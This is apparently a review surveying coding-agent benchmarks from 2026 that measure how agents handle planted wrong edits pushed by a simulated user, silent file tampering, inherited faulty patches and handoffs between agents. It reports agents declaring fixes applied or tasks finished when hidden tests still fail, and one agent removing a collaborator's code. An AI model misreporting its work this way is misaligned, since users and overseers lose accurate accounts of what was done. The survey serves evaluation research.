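| GPT 5.5 | 38.0% | 38.0% | 64.0% | 56.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 50.0% | 48.0% | 18.0% | 12.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.1% | 32.8% | 19.4% | 16.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 36.0% | 26.0% | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34.0% | 32.0% | 4.1% | 2.0% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 32.6% | 24.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 30.6% | 24.6% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 20.0% | 14.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

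The mean loss was 4.9 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.4 on DeepSWE. The DeepSWE figure understates the damage because five of the nine models solved fewer than 5% of the tasks even without the conflicting edits, so their scores could barely fall. The other four lost 6.6 points on average.

The results for any single model are uncertain because they rest on few runs. With 25 tasks and two runs of each, Claude's 10-point drop on DeepSWE is a difference of five runs out of fifty. Planted edits barely affect Claude and GPT 5.5 on SWE-bench Verified. There is weak evidence from DeepSWE that the edits do affect them when the surrounding task is large, but confirming this would take many more tasks.

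Tan and colleagues also varied the number of edits. On SWE-Bench Pro the mean loss grew from 3.9 points with one edit to 6.7 with five. On DeepSWE the loss levelled off, and Claude and GPT 5.5 lost about half as much with three edits as with one. The researchers suggest that repeated edits help a strong agent find the conflict, but the sample is small and the pattern could also be due to chance.

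### Message, interruption or wrong code

In a run with a planted edit, unlike an undisturbed run, files change without the agent editing them, a message arrives, and the new code is wrong. Tan and colleagues tried to separate the effects of these differences.

The control for interruption was a small, correct fragment of the accepted fix, which barely changed the average over seven models, as the previous section reported. The wrong edits lowered that average by 7.2 points. The two conditions also differ in the number of interruptions, since the correct fragment was inserted once and the wrong edit up to three times. A correct fragment might also make up for the disruption it causes. An edit that neither helps nor hurts would have been a better control, but the study doesn't include one.

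They tested the message and the code separately on four models, with one run each. The figures are changes in resolve rate, in points.

| Model | Messages only | Wrong edit, no message | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |

Silent edits lowered every model's score, by 1.0 to 9.5 points, which Tan and colleagues describe as a consistent decline. Messages without any edit changed scores little, though two models gained 2.5 and 3.0 points. Those gains are probably mostly noise, and the silent-edit losses of 1.0, 2.5 and 4.0 points are not much larger. Only MiniMax M2.7's loss of 9.5 points is clearly larger than the noise.

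The table is still the best evidence on whether agents fail because they obey the user. Averaged over the four models, the silent edit lowers performance by 4.3 points and the edit with messages lowers it by 4.6. If agents failed mainly because they gave way to a confident user, removing the user's messages should have helped much more.

The silent condition still allows one kind of persuasion, because several of the published edits include a code comment defending them. One comment, in the astronomy library Astropy, explains that the new lines preserve a long-standing way of accessing data. An agent that received no message can still read this and take the lines for a deliberate choice by the project's developers.

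### Seeing the edit, rejecting it, repairing it

Tan and colleagues audited all 526 runs in which a model failed a task with the edit but had solved it without the edit. GPT 5.5 labelled each run twice, in separate calls that didn't identify the model that had produced it, and the two labels agreed on the main cause in 93.9% of cases. This shows that the labelling is consistent but not that it is correct, since a model can repeat its own mistake.

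In 63.3% of these failures, the wrong edit was still active at the end. In the page bug, the agent would submit with the planted line `items = items - 1` still in place, so its new division would be correct but use the wrong number. In another 13.9%, the agent replaced the edit with something else that was also wrong. In 11.6%, it repaired only part of the problem, as if it had removed the subtraction from `page_count` but missed the same subtraction in a second function. In 5.5%, the decisive mistake was in code away from the edit. The rest had other defects, inadequate testing or no clear cause.

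An agent that leaves a planted edit in the code may or may not have noticed it. Four of the published failures concern the same Django bug. When a site uses several databases, one function saves a renamed record to the default database instead of the one it is working on. The correct fix adds `using=db` to the save call. The planted edit makes the function return early for every database except the default, so the corrected line never runs for the databases that need it.

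MiniMax M2.7 printed the whole file, including the planted lines, to check its fix. It then declared the fix applied and reran its test script. Qwen3-Coder even noted that the function already contained a condition that returned early, but it used 32 tool calls, compared with 7 in its undisturbed run. Both models failed even though they had seen the wrong code, so telling them to reread the file would not have been enough.

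The models fail in different ways. MiniMax M2.7, MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each left the conflicting edit in place in more than 70% of their audited failures. Claude Opus 4.8 left it in place in 17.2% and replaced it incorrectly in 37.9%. Overall, Claude changed or removed the edit in 79.3% of its failures, compared with 18.0% for MiniMax M2.7. Claude's percentages are consistent with a total of only 29 runs, so the sample is small.

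Across the nine models, those that challenged the edit more often in their failed runs tended to lose fewer points (rank correlation 0.80). Rejecting the edit isn't sufficient for a correct fix, but it is nearly necessary, because the validation is designed to rule out edits that a correct fix can ignore.

Tan and colleagues took a smaller sample of ten runs from each model, with equal numbers of successes and failures where possible, and labelled what the agent did after the last conflicting edit. In 64 of the 90 runs, the agent acted against the edit, and 18 of those 64 (28%) still failed.

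That 28% partly reflects how the researchers chose the runs. They report a sample of 47 successes and 43 failures, and agents tried to reject the edit in 46 of the successes and 18 of the failures. If those proportions held for a model that solves 70% of its tasks, about 15% of the runs in which it tried to reject the edit would fail. The sample also appears to include only runs that received all three edits, which leaves out runs in which agents blocked the later edits by rewriting the code.

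Agents that were more active after the edit did not reject it more often. GPT 5.5 acted against the last edit in nine of its ten runs, and Kimi K2.6 did so in eight, despite running more than three times as many read commands. The number of tests an agent ran didn't separate successes from failures either.

### When the user insists

Hidden tests give an agent that keeps the user's code the same score whether it overlooked the code or chose to respect the user's wishes. In ordinary use, a developer who has said three times that a change must stay may well expect the agent to leave it, or at least to raise the problem and wait. SWE-Touch counts neither response as a success. The simulated user's instructions forbid it to apologize or express doubt, so an agent that objects cannot persuade it, and an agent that gives way fails the task.

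The messages are also less coherent than a real user's. In the Django database runs, the simulated user claimed to have written the agent's `using=db` fix. In GPT 5.5's published failure, on the Astropy edit, the simulated user's third message called the planted condition "your added condition" and argued that it was redundant. GPT 5.5 had seen the planted lines in the `git diff` output after the first message and had decided to build on them without reverting anything. It ended up trying to reconcile the issue with a user who had reversed its position.

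A smaller limitation is that no code change reached the files in 6.4% of runs. If those runs were unharmed, the average loss among the others would be about 8.2 points instead of 7.7, so including them hardly changes the result.

### Edits the agent should keep

An agent could do well on SWE-Touch by reverting everything it did not write. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the opposite case, where the inserted change is legitimate and the agent has to finish its task without destroying it. The researchers save the agent's history and files at a scheduled point and continue twice from there, once undisturbed and once with the change. This controls the comparison more tightly than SWE-Touch, which uses separate runs that may already have diverged before the change.

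All 17 systems tested did worse after a change. The best, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67.35% of the undisturbed continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. That drop isn't comparable with SWE-Touch's 7.7-point drop. The 120 scenarios cover much more than code edits, including expired tool sessions and revised goals. The scoring is also stricter, because after a change an agent can fail for not looking at the new state before its next edit, even if its final code is correct.

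Agents did much better when a user added new code in the region they were working on. Kimi-K3 succeeded in both continuations 63.50% of the time in these scenarios, compared with 8.20% over the whole benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 60.80%. In one Astropy scenario, a maintainer added a lock around the code that GPT-5.6 Sol was about to repair. Sol reread the file, kept the lock and made its repair inside the locked section.

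Sol did worse in a Django scenario. A collaborator had added an interface that controls when Django may combine database migrations. Sol first used the interface, then removed it while fixing the original bug. All 39 of the original tests still passed because none of them covered the collaborator's addition. Only the separate check that Huang and colleagues had written for the interface detected its removal.

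In both benchmarks the agent has to compare unfamiliar code with what the task requires. An agent that habitually restores files to the last commit will remove both planted bugs and a colleague's work. Nobody has yet run the same agents on both sets of edits, which would show how many can tell the two kinds apart.

### Silent changes

Suppose the agent fixing the page bug has written `math.ceil(items / size)` and its script has printed 6. An experimenter then restores `items // size` without telling the agent. This fault would be harder to notice than a planted line because the file again matches its last committed version, so `git diff` prints nothing, while the agent's context still contains the edit and the successful check. To find the fault, the agent would have to reread the line or run the script again.

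No published study appears to insert conflicting edits while a coding agent works. The closest is the silent condition in SWE-Touch, where the program can restore planted code without telling the agent that deleted it. Tan and colleagues don't report how often that happened or whether agents noticed. In *SWE-Cycle* (2026), an automated judge sometimes reverts an agent's changes to see whether the agent's own tests then fail, but only after the agent has finished working.

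In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) test conflicting edits outside code repair. They put a false fact in one of the documents an agent needs to answer a question, then restore the true version as soon as the agent has read it. The file then contains the correct answer, but the agent's context still contains the false one. Claude Sonnet 5 answered 20 of 40 questions correctly, GLM 5.2 answered 15 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 24. All three answered all 40 correctly when nobody tampered with the files.

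A one-line alert that the file had been modified raised the scores to 26, 23 and 31. A stronger version, which showed the agent exactly what had changed and blocked its answer until it had looked at the change, raised them to 36, 31 and 38 but used many more tokens. Many agents that knew about a change still answered from the old text. These agents could only search and read files, whereas a coding agent can also run the program, which gives it another chance to discover that its information is out of date.

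Huang and colleagues found something similar when they helped five systems after a change by adding a notice, then a fresh view of the current state, and finally deleting the conversation from before the change. Deleting the old conversation helped four of the five systems more than either other step. Even with all three steps, no system succeeded in both continuations more than 17.54% of the time.

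Models are also poor at reporting tampering. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) altered 19 models' answers while the models were writing them. The change measurably affected every model, making the words that followed less predictable to the model itself. Almost none reported interference, and those that mentioned an oddity attributed it to a typo, a joke or an error in the question.

Coding agents occasionally trace an unannounced change to its source. In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026), researchers rewrote a project's code before the run so that it looked different but behaved the same. One agent running on a MiniMax model read the commit history, saw that the strange code came from the latest commit, and reverted it before finishing its own patch. Reading the commit history would not expose an edit in SWE-Touch, where the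 changes are uncommitted and mixed with the agent's own in the working files.

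## Wrong patches inherited as finished work

An agent that takes over a nearly correct patch often does worse than the same agent starting from nothing. In the SWE-Residual study, five models solved between 51.1% and 72.2% of 90 DeepSWE tasks from a clean start. When they started from a patch that another agent had wrongly declared finished, they solved between 13.0% and 33.5%, although the median patch already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests.

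These patches add a median of 1,164 lines and touch nine files, whereas the edits that Tan and colleagues planted in SWE-Touch averaged seven lines. They also arrive without a message, so nobody defends the code or warns about it.

### From a failed submission to a starting state

Li and colleagues first gave the DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench tasks to three predecessor agents, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731, Qwen-3.8-27B and GLM-5.3. Each predecessor had eight hours per task, so that most runs would end in a submission rather than a timeout.

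A program then kept the runs in which the predecessor made real changes and declared the task complete but still failed the hidden tests. It dropped runs that ended because of a crashed container or a failed model request. The two human reviewers judged each remaining candidate from the request, the changed code and GLM-5.3's summary of the run. They checked that the hidden tests matched the request and required a coherent attempt at the task.

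Li and colleagues rebuilt each of the 207 candidates that passed the review and reran the hidden tests. They dropped another nine because the rebuild failed, the environment was unusable, or the tests gave no valid failure. The remaining 198 states come from 111 tasks: 165 from 90 DeepSWE tasks and 33 from 21 Terminal-Bench tasks.

Most of the DeepSWE states are working projects with something missing or wrong in the new feature. In 147 of the 165, every test that passed before the predecessor began still passes, and in 88 only one to three tests fail. Terminal-Bench tasks have few tests, so all 33 Terminal-Bench states fail just one or two, and eight of those states pass none.

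For example, suppose a user asks for the page-count library to include page numbers in the search results, the exported file and the printed report. The first agent adds them to the search results and the exported file, writes tests for both, sees them pass and submits. The next agent receives the user's request and a folder in which two thirds of the feature works. It has the same prompt, tools and budget as in a clean run, and it can discard the inherited changes with one Git command.

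### Results for five agents

The table gives each model's clean score, its recovery rate from inherited states on the same tasks, and the gap between them in points. The gaps come from unrounded scores.

| Model | DeepSWE, clean | DeepSWE, inherited | Gap | Terminal-Bench, clean | Terminal-Bench, inherited | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 72.2% | 20.0% | 52.2 | 47.6% | 14.3% | 33.3 |
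| GLM-5.3-Flash | 68.9% | 15.4% | 53.5 | 38.1% | 14.3% | 23.8 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 65.6% | 33.5% | 32.0 | 71.4% | 36.5% | 34.9 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 57.8% | 13.0% | 44.8 | 42.9% | 20.6% | 22.2 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 51.1% | 30.6% | 20.6 | 33.3% | 12.7% | 20.6 |

Every model lost at least 20 points on both benchmarks. The Terminal-Bench figures are much less certain because each of the 21 tasks is worth 4.8 points, so the gaps there are four to seven tasks. Li and colleagues give no error margins.

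With both benchmarks pooled, all five agents did worse whichever model wrote the faulty patch, by 19.0 to 51.8 points. Qwen-3.8-Flash lost about as much on patches from the other Qwen model (19.3 points) as on those from DeepSeek (19.0), so it showed no particular weakness to mistakes from its own family.

### The changed ranking on DeepSWE

Gemini and GLM ranked first and second on DeepSWE from a clean start, but third and fourth from inherited states, behind GPT-6-Sol and Qwen. Li and colleagues call this a reversal, though it is closer to a reshuffle, since Kimi ranked near the bottom both times. The rank correlation between the two rankings is −0.1, so for these five models, the ranking from a clean start barely predicted the ranking from inherited states.

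Gemini's lead over GPT-6-Sol from a clean start was six tasks out of 90, which is well within chance. The reversal between GLM and Qwen is less likely to be chance. GLM led Qwen by 17.8 points from a clean start and trailed it by 15.2 points from inherited states. The standard errors of those differences are roughly 7 and 6 points, so each is about two and a half standard errors from zero.

The conditional failure rates help separate two reasons Qwen did well. On DeepSWE tasks that each agent had solved from a clean start, Qwen failed 63.4% of the time from inherited states and GLM failed 79.0%. That is equivalent to Qwen recovering on about 17 of the 46 tasks it could solve from a clean start, and GLM on about 13 of its 62.

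But Qwen's recovery rate corresponds to about 28 tasks in all. The other 11 must come from the 44 tasks that Qwen had failed from a clean start. GLM solved about one task that it had failed from a clean start, and Gemini about two.

Qwen's gap of 20.6 points is a net figure that understates its losses. It lost about 29 tasks that it had solved alone and gained about 11 that it had not. Some of the 11 will be due to bad luck in the single clean run, but a model that often fails to build a large feature from scratch may still be able to finish one that is almost done.

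### What the agents did with the patch

In the failed runs, agents showed what Li and colleagues call acceptance bias, treating the inherited work as the definition of what remained to be done instead of checking it against the request. They measured this on DeepSWE, where they had every hidden test result and could compare each final patch with the reference solution.

| Model | Initially failing tests passed, clean | Initially failing tests passed, inherited | Runs changing a left-out file, clean | Runs changing a left-out file, inherited | Inherited lines kept in failed runs | Failed runs that end with the same tests failing | Steps, relative to clean run |
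|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 87.3% | 23.4% | 40.5% | 6.7% | 95.7% | 78.9% | 0.57 |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 88.4% | 27.5% | 43.5% | 9.4% | 97.2% | 76.8% | 0.70 |
| Kimi-K2.8-Preview | 77.6% | 14.4% | 45.7% | 8.1% | 98.6% | 88.2% | 0.56 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 84.1% | 47.7% | 41.2% | 15.0% | 91.1% | 58.9% | 1.02 |
| Qwen-3.8-Flash | 72.8% | 39.1% | 47.9% | 14.6% | 86.4% | 72.0% | 0.84 |

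In 58.9% to 88.2% of failed runs, exactly the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the start. This is partly because many DeepSWE states start with very few failing tests. If a state has only one and the agent breaks nothing else, a failed run must end with that same test failing.

Inheriting a wrong patch made the tests much harder for agents to pass. From a clean start, agents passed 72.8% to 88.4% of the tests that failed in the inherited state. Starting from the inherited state, the same agents passed only 14.4% to 47.7% of them.

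Failed runs kept 86.4% to 98.6% of the lines their predecessor had written, but a correct repair would also keep most of them. If 40 of 1,164 added lines are wrong, an agent that rewrites only those 40 keeps 96.6%. Comparing runs of the same model is more informative. For Gemini, Qwen and GLM, runs that kept more than the model's median share of inherited lines succeeded 14.0 to 22.7 percentage points less often than runs that kept less. The kind of defect could explain part of this gap, because a defect that is hard to see leads to both few edits and failure.

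The best evidence comes from files that the reference solution changes but the predecessor left alone, such as the module that prints the report in the invented example. Agents changed at least one of these files in 40.5% to 47.9% of runs from a clean start, compared with 6.7% to 15.0% from the inherited state. Not every such file needs a change, because a predecessor can sometimes implement a feature correctly in other files, but every state in the comparison fails the hidden tests.

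Agents inspected the inherited work in some way in every run, although Li and colleagues count even `git status`, which only lists the names of changed files. In 37.6% to 64.0% of runs, agents also opened files the patch had left out, but they mostly left them unchanged. No agent discarded the patch and started over. In one run, Gemini-3.8-Flash submitted the inherited work without changing any files.

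Li and colleagues sampled 30 failed runs from each of four models. GPT-6-Sol named the defect in the inherited work and tried to repair it in 11 of its 30 sampled runs, while Gemini, Qwen and GLM each did so in at most two. GPT-6-Sol also repaired 20.1% of the initially failing tests in its failed runs, compared with 10.4% to 13.7% for the other three. It still lost 32.0 points, so noticing the defect was often not enough.

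The sample includes only failures, so it is a poor measure of how often a model notices defects. Qwen rarely named the defect in its failed runs, but it had the smallest gap. It may have noticed as many defects as GPT-6-Sol and repaired more of them, and the sample would exclude those successful runs.

### Deference, effort or blindness to omissions

Acceptance bias describes what agents do, and it could have at least three causes. The agent may defer to existing code because it assumes someone wrote it that way on purpose, it may be saving effort, or it may not notice that anything is missing. These causes imply different predictions and different remedies.

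A deferring agent would see that the patch departs from the request and leave it anyway. Good evidence shows that agents defer to existing code when the choice is a matter of style. In *Precedent or Intent?*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked four agents to add a feature to a small web application. Two implementations of the feature would pass the tests, such as returning an identifier as a number or as a string. When the existing code consistently used the option the agents did not normally choose, they followed the existing code in 359 of 360 runs.

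That experiment is limited as evidence about bugs because the task description told the agents to follow the conventions of the existing code, and both options were correct. Zhu and colleagues also found that two agents made the intended choice in 59 of 60 runs when a written rule gave the new instruction priority over existing code, compared with none of 60 without guidance. If deference explained the SWE-Residual results, a similar sentence in the prompt should close much of the gap, but Li and colleagues did not test one.

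The sampled failures are evidence against deliberate deference, because an agent that saw a defect and chose to leave it alone would probably mention it somewhere in its run. Three of the four models identified and tried to repair a defect in at most two of 30 failures. The agents may still have deferred in a looser sense, by trusting the patch enough never to check it.

Low effort can't be the whole explanation for the lost successes, because GPT-6-Sol took about as many steps from inherited states as from a clean start and still lost half its successes. Four of the five agents took fewer steps from inherited states, and the three that lost the most successes cut their steps the most relative to their clean runs. This pattern fits agents saving effort, but an agent that takes over a nearly finished feature should need fewer steps even if it works carefully.

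If agents don't notice omissions, that would explain why they open the files their predecessor missed and leave them unchanged. `git diff` shows only what the predecessor changed. In the invented example, it would show page numbers added to the search results and the exported file, but nothing about the printed report. To find the omission, the agent has to go through the request item by item and check whether the code for each one exists.

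Language models have trouble with a simpler version of this in *AbsenceBench* (2025), which gives a model a document and a copy with some lines deleted and asks it to list the missing lines. The documents include code changes from GitHub.

If this explanation is right, agents should recover less often when the inherited patch leaves something out than when it gets something wrong. Li and colleagues do not report these cases separately. The explanation needs a further assumption, because the same agents do well from a clean start, when everything is missing. Presumably they decide what to do based on the request when they start clean, but based on the patch when they inherit one.

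A more direct experiment would tell the agent part of the answer. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) describes a suitable design for runs that fail from an ordinary start. Researchers replay the failed run until just before submission, send a message correcting the agent's mistaken claim, and ask it to revise and resubmit its patch. If agents in SWE-Residual repaired the patch once told what was missing, that would suggest they had failed to notice the gap. If a bare warning that the earlier attempt had failed were enough, the problem would be misplaced trust or low effort. If neither helped, the agents would be failing at the repair itself, as GPT-6-Sol apparently often does.

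### Tasks that a predecessor had failed

Every inherited state comes from a task that at least one predecessor failed, so these tasks are harder than average. Comparing recovery rates with clean runs on the same tasks largely controls for this, because difficulty lowers both scores. On the 36 tasks with states from GLM-5.3, clean scores ranged from 33.3% to 47.2%, compared with 47.7% to 67.6% over all 111 tasks. Recovery rates on those 36 tasks also fell, to between 2.8% and 19.4%.

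The selection favours errors that are hard to notice, and the clean runs cannot correct for this. A predecessor that noticed its mistake would have fixed it or kept working, so most of the submitted failures got past the agent's own checks. The gaps in SWE-Residual therefore apply to these errors, which are the relevant case for a user who returns to work that an agent has called finished. Recovery-Bench also includes failed runs that the earlier agent never submitted.

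SWE-Residual's results do not show how much a user loses on average by trusting inherited work, because real inherited work is sometimes correct. Suppose a predecessor gets 70% of its tasks right, and the next agent leaves all of those alone and recovers 20% of the others. It ends with 76% of the tasks solved, so accepting patches lowers the score by much less than a 52-point gap suggests. Deleting the inherited work at once is the best simple policy in SWE-Residual and would give every agent roughly its clean score, but in practice it would also destroy correct work. On FixedBench, another 2026 benchmark, agents already make unnecessary changes when an issue has been fixed.

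### Building on one's own earlier fixes

A patch can also cause trouble after its task is over. *ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) collects 100 chains of real bug fixes, 304 bugs in total, from 54 Python projects. The bugs in a chain appear in the order the project fixed them, and their fixes overlap in files, functions or classes. Nearly all the chains contain three bugs.

In the oracle condition, the agent works on each bug in a repository that already contains the project's own fixes for the earlier ones. In the sequential condition, it works through the bugs in order, starting each one from the code it left after the previous one. A new conversation starts for every bug, so only the repository carries over.

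Averaged over seven models and three ways of managing context, agents solved 58.9% of bugs in the oracle condition and 36.5% in the sequential one. All 21 combinations did worse in the sequential condition. The loss grows along the chain. The scores by position below are averaged over the three ways of managing context.

| Model | Oracle: bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 | Sequential: bug 1 | Bug 2 | Bug 3 |
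|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 60.0% | 68.0% | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 68.5% | 71.0% | 61.0% | 39.0% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.1% | 63.9% | 66.3% | 59.8% | 36.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 50.2% | 61.9% | 59.1% | 50.5% | 32.0% | 21.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 51.2% | 58.1% | 56.4% | 51.9% | 33.7% | 20.6% |
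| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44.3% | 48.8% | 53.3% | 44.7% | 24.7% | 15.1% |

Agents start the first bug from identical code in both conditions, and their scores on it are almost equal. In the oracle condition, the later bugs are, if anything, easier than the first, so their difficulty can't explain the decline in the sequential condition.

The size of the drop is in doubt, however. In an appendix, Jin and colleagues break the scores down by the dataset each chain came from. Weighted by the number of chains, these scores average about 57% for the oracle condition, close to the main result, but about 49% for the sequential condition, compared with 36.5% in the main result. Both sets of figures supposedly average over the same models and settings, so the true drop may be nearer 8 points than 22.

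Agents that kept their conversation from one bug to the next solved 36.9% of bugs on average, compared with 36.5% for agents that did not. Only GPT-5.5 gained noticeably, from 42.2% to 46.8%. Access to the reasoning behind its earlier patch did not usually help an agent correct it.

### How an incomplete fix breaks a later correct one

Suppose the page-count library has a second function, `last_page`, which divides and rounds down just as `page_count` does. A user reports that the last page of results is missing. The maintainers correct both functions, but the agent corrects only `page_count`, which the report describes. Another user then asks for a button that jumps to the last page. The agent writes a button that calls `last_page`, as the maintainers did. For 101 results, the agent's button goes to page 5 but the hidden test requires page 6, so the task fails even though the new code is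 correct.

GPT-5.5 did something similar in Amaranth, a toolkit for designing computer hardware. The project's fix for the first bug changes four source files, but the agent edited only two. It then made the right change for the second bug, but a test that depends on the missing part of the first fix still failed. It solved the second bug in the oracle condition.

Leaving out part or all of a fix can do wider damage. In a library for Brazilian identity numbers and postcodes, GPT-5.5 changed only two of the seven files that the second fix required. After the third bug, the test program could no longer load the test suite, so the run scored zero regardless of how good its last patch was. DeepSeek V4 Pro once submitted only a script that reproduced a bug and left the faulty file unchanged. At the next bug, several tests that had been passing failed.

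Jin and colleagues call a bug a chain error if the agent solves it in the oracle condition but fails it in the sequential one. In one of the three context settings, 318 of the 663 failures (48%) at the second and third positions were chain errors. Some of these will be due to chance, since an agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in another. Among the chain errors that the researchers could trace to a single shared file, the earlier patch had done too little about nine times as often as it had done too much.

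When agents did too much, they usually edited a file that the task did not require them to change. In DSPy, a library for building programs on language models, GPT-5.5 changed an extra file while fixing the second bug. The third bug needed a change to the same file, and four tests that used to pass then failed.

The sequential scores also include some failures that no agent could have avoided. A later hidden test may call a function by the name the project's developers gave it in an earlier fix, and an agent that chose another name will fail. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some tests in their source datasets enforce details missing from the bug reports.

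### When the agent's earlier work is correct

The share of chains in which an agent solved every bug fell only from 20.0% in the oracle condition to 17.0% in the sequential condition, so nearly all the loss must be in chains where at least one fix failed. This suggests that agents can build on their own code well enough when it is correct.

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, tested this more directly. They built 100 sequences of three maintenance tasks from 50 Python projects. Five coding systems, each running on two models, attempted every later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the system's own earlier changes, for a total of 1,996 pairs of attempts.

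Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often when they started from their own code (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). The loss grew to 14.0 points when the tests from earlier tasks also had to pass. On the first task of each sequence, where the starting code is identical, the own-code runs did 1.8 points better, a difference due to chance alone. SWE-Residual has only one clean run per task, so it can't be used to measure this variation.

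Pan and colleagues then split the pairs by the state of the inherited code. In 68% of the pairs, the agent's earlier work already failed at least one earlier test, and agents starting from that code solved the new task 7.6 percentage points less often than agents starting from the developers' code. Only 1.9% of these runs ended with all the tests passing. Nobody had asked the agents to repair the old failures, and the tests were hidden, so this figure is not comparable with a recovery rate in SWE-Residual, where the original request covers everything that is wrong.

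When the inherited code passed all the earlier tests and had not already solved the new task, agents did 2.7 points better starting from their own code, but the interval, from −0.5 to +6.1, includes zero. The 619 pairs in this comparison are easier tasks than the rest, but both starting points were tested on the same tasks.

In one of their cases, an agent copied its own earlier mistake. Claude Code, running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had to add a function that reads a code patch from a string. The project's developers wrap the string so that the program can read it like a file, which keeps the line endings. The agent split the string into lines, which removes them, and the hidden tests failed. The next task was to let another part of the library accept strings. The agent solved it when it started from the developers' code. When it started from its own code, it read the line-splitting function,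 used the same method again and failed.

A patch that passes the earlier tests can also cause failures later. The same agent had to make a scheduling library work under Python 3, which lacks the older function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file, while the agent rewrote only the lines that the task exercised. Its version passed the tests for that task and the next one. Later code from the project's history then used `xrange` again, and on the third task eight of ten tests crashed in code unrelated to the request.

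## Resuming a run that has already gone wrong

In SWE-Residual, Li and colleagues gave their agents only the project files left by an earlier run, a setup they call blind continuation. These files show the result of the earlier work but not the steps that led to it. Other researchers also provide some or all of the record of the run, meaning the earlier agent's commands, their output and the comments it wrote while working.

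With the page bug, a successor would see from the record that the first agent had tested `items // size + 1` only on 101 results, which might prompt it to try 100. But it would also see the first agent's comment that the bug is fixed, and might believe it.

### Taking over with and without the record

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, measured how much the record of a run helps the agent that takes it over. They chose 75 SWE-bench Verified tasks from the 15-minutes-to-one-hour and one-to-four-hour difficulty levels and had an agent running on Qwen3.6-27B start each one. They saved the state of each run at up to three moments: after the first edit to the source code, after the first test or build result that followed an edit, and after the first edit that followed a failed check. All 75 runs reached the first two moments and 31 reached the third, which gives 181 handoff points.

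Each of three successor models then took over from every point four times, always with the same files, the original request and a notice that a previous agent had worked on the task and might have solved it, partly solved it or got it wrong. One version added nothing else. The others added the full log of the earlier run, a free-form summary of it, or structured notes with fixed fields such as the files changed, the last test command and what remained uncertain. Because of the notice, even the files-only successors had more information than the agents in SWE-Residual.

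In the table, an event is one action by the model or one result returned to it. Prompt tokens measure all the text the model reads over the run. The table gives the median of each.

| Successor | Received with the files | Tasks solved | Events | Prompt tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Nothing | 46.4% | 99 | 1.63 |
| | Full log | 52.5% | 41 | 0.81 |
| | Summary | 51.4% | 53 | 0.60 |
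| | Structured notes | 50.8% | 55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Nothing | 42.5% | 49 | 0.74 |
| | Full log | 49.2% | 21 | 0.30 |
| | Summary | 44.2% | 33 | 0.32 |
| | Structured notes | 43.6% | 39 | 0.32 |
| Devstral Small 2 24B | Nothing | 34.3% | 175 | 3.94 |
| | Full log | 49.2% | 73 | 1.66 |
| | Summary | 43.6% | 123 | 2.30 |
| | Structured notes | 44.8% | 125 | 2.30 |

The full log cut the median number of events by more than half for every successor, and the notes cut it by 20% to 46%. The median first prompt was 87,000 characters with the log, compared with about 10,000 with either kind of notes. Successors with the log still read much less text in total than those with only the files, because they took fewer steps. These figures leave out the work of writing the notes. The reductions held up when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen takeovers three times each, and when they let Gemma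 and Devstral do the first part of the work.

The effect on success was smaller and less certain. Devstral gained most from the log, solving 33 handoff points that it had failed with the files alone and failing 6 that it had solved without the log. Qwen and Gemma also gained from the log, but chance would produce gains that large about three times in a hundred, which is weak evidence when the study makes nine such comparisons. The gains from notes were clear only for Devstral.

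At 61 of the 181 handoff points, the code already passed the hidden tests, so the successor only had to leave it working. Devstral broke 14 of these 61 solutions with files alone and 3 with the log. This difference accounts for 11 of the 27 extra tasks that Devstral solved with the log.

At another 110 points the task was still unsolved, and no successor solved more than 28.2% of these, whichever version of the record it had. Some of the earlier work was merely unfinished, so the clearest cases of a run in trouble are the 31 points that followed a failed check. At those points, giving the successor the log raised Qwen's successes from 11 to 15, Gemma's from 12 to 14 and Devstral's from 6 to 12. A successor with only the files cannot tell which check failed or why the previous agent made its last edit.

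Whether a successor agent does better with a log or with notes depends on which details the notes keep. In one task from Sphinx, a documentation generator, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes named the relevant test and described what was uncertain about the partial fix. In a task from pytest, a testing tool, the structured notes left it unclear whether the last check had passed. The successor with those notes failed, while those with the log and the summary succeeded. Each version ran once per handoff point, so chance could also explain either result.

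The structured notes include a field for the state of the task, which may have given successors information they would lack in real use. The published example reads "unresolved; needs completion". If that label came from the hidden tests, successors could tell from it whether the inherited code was correct. The structured notes worked no better overall than free-form summaries, so any such help was probably small.

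### When the stronger model takes over

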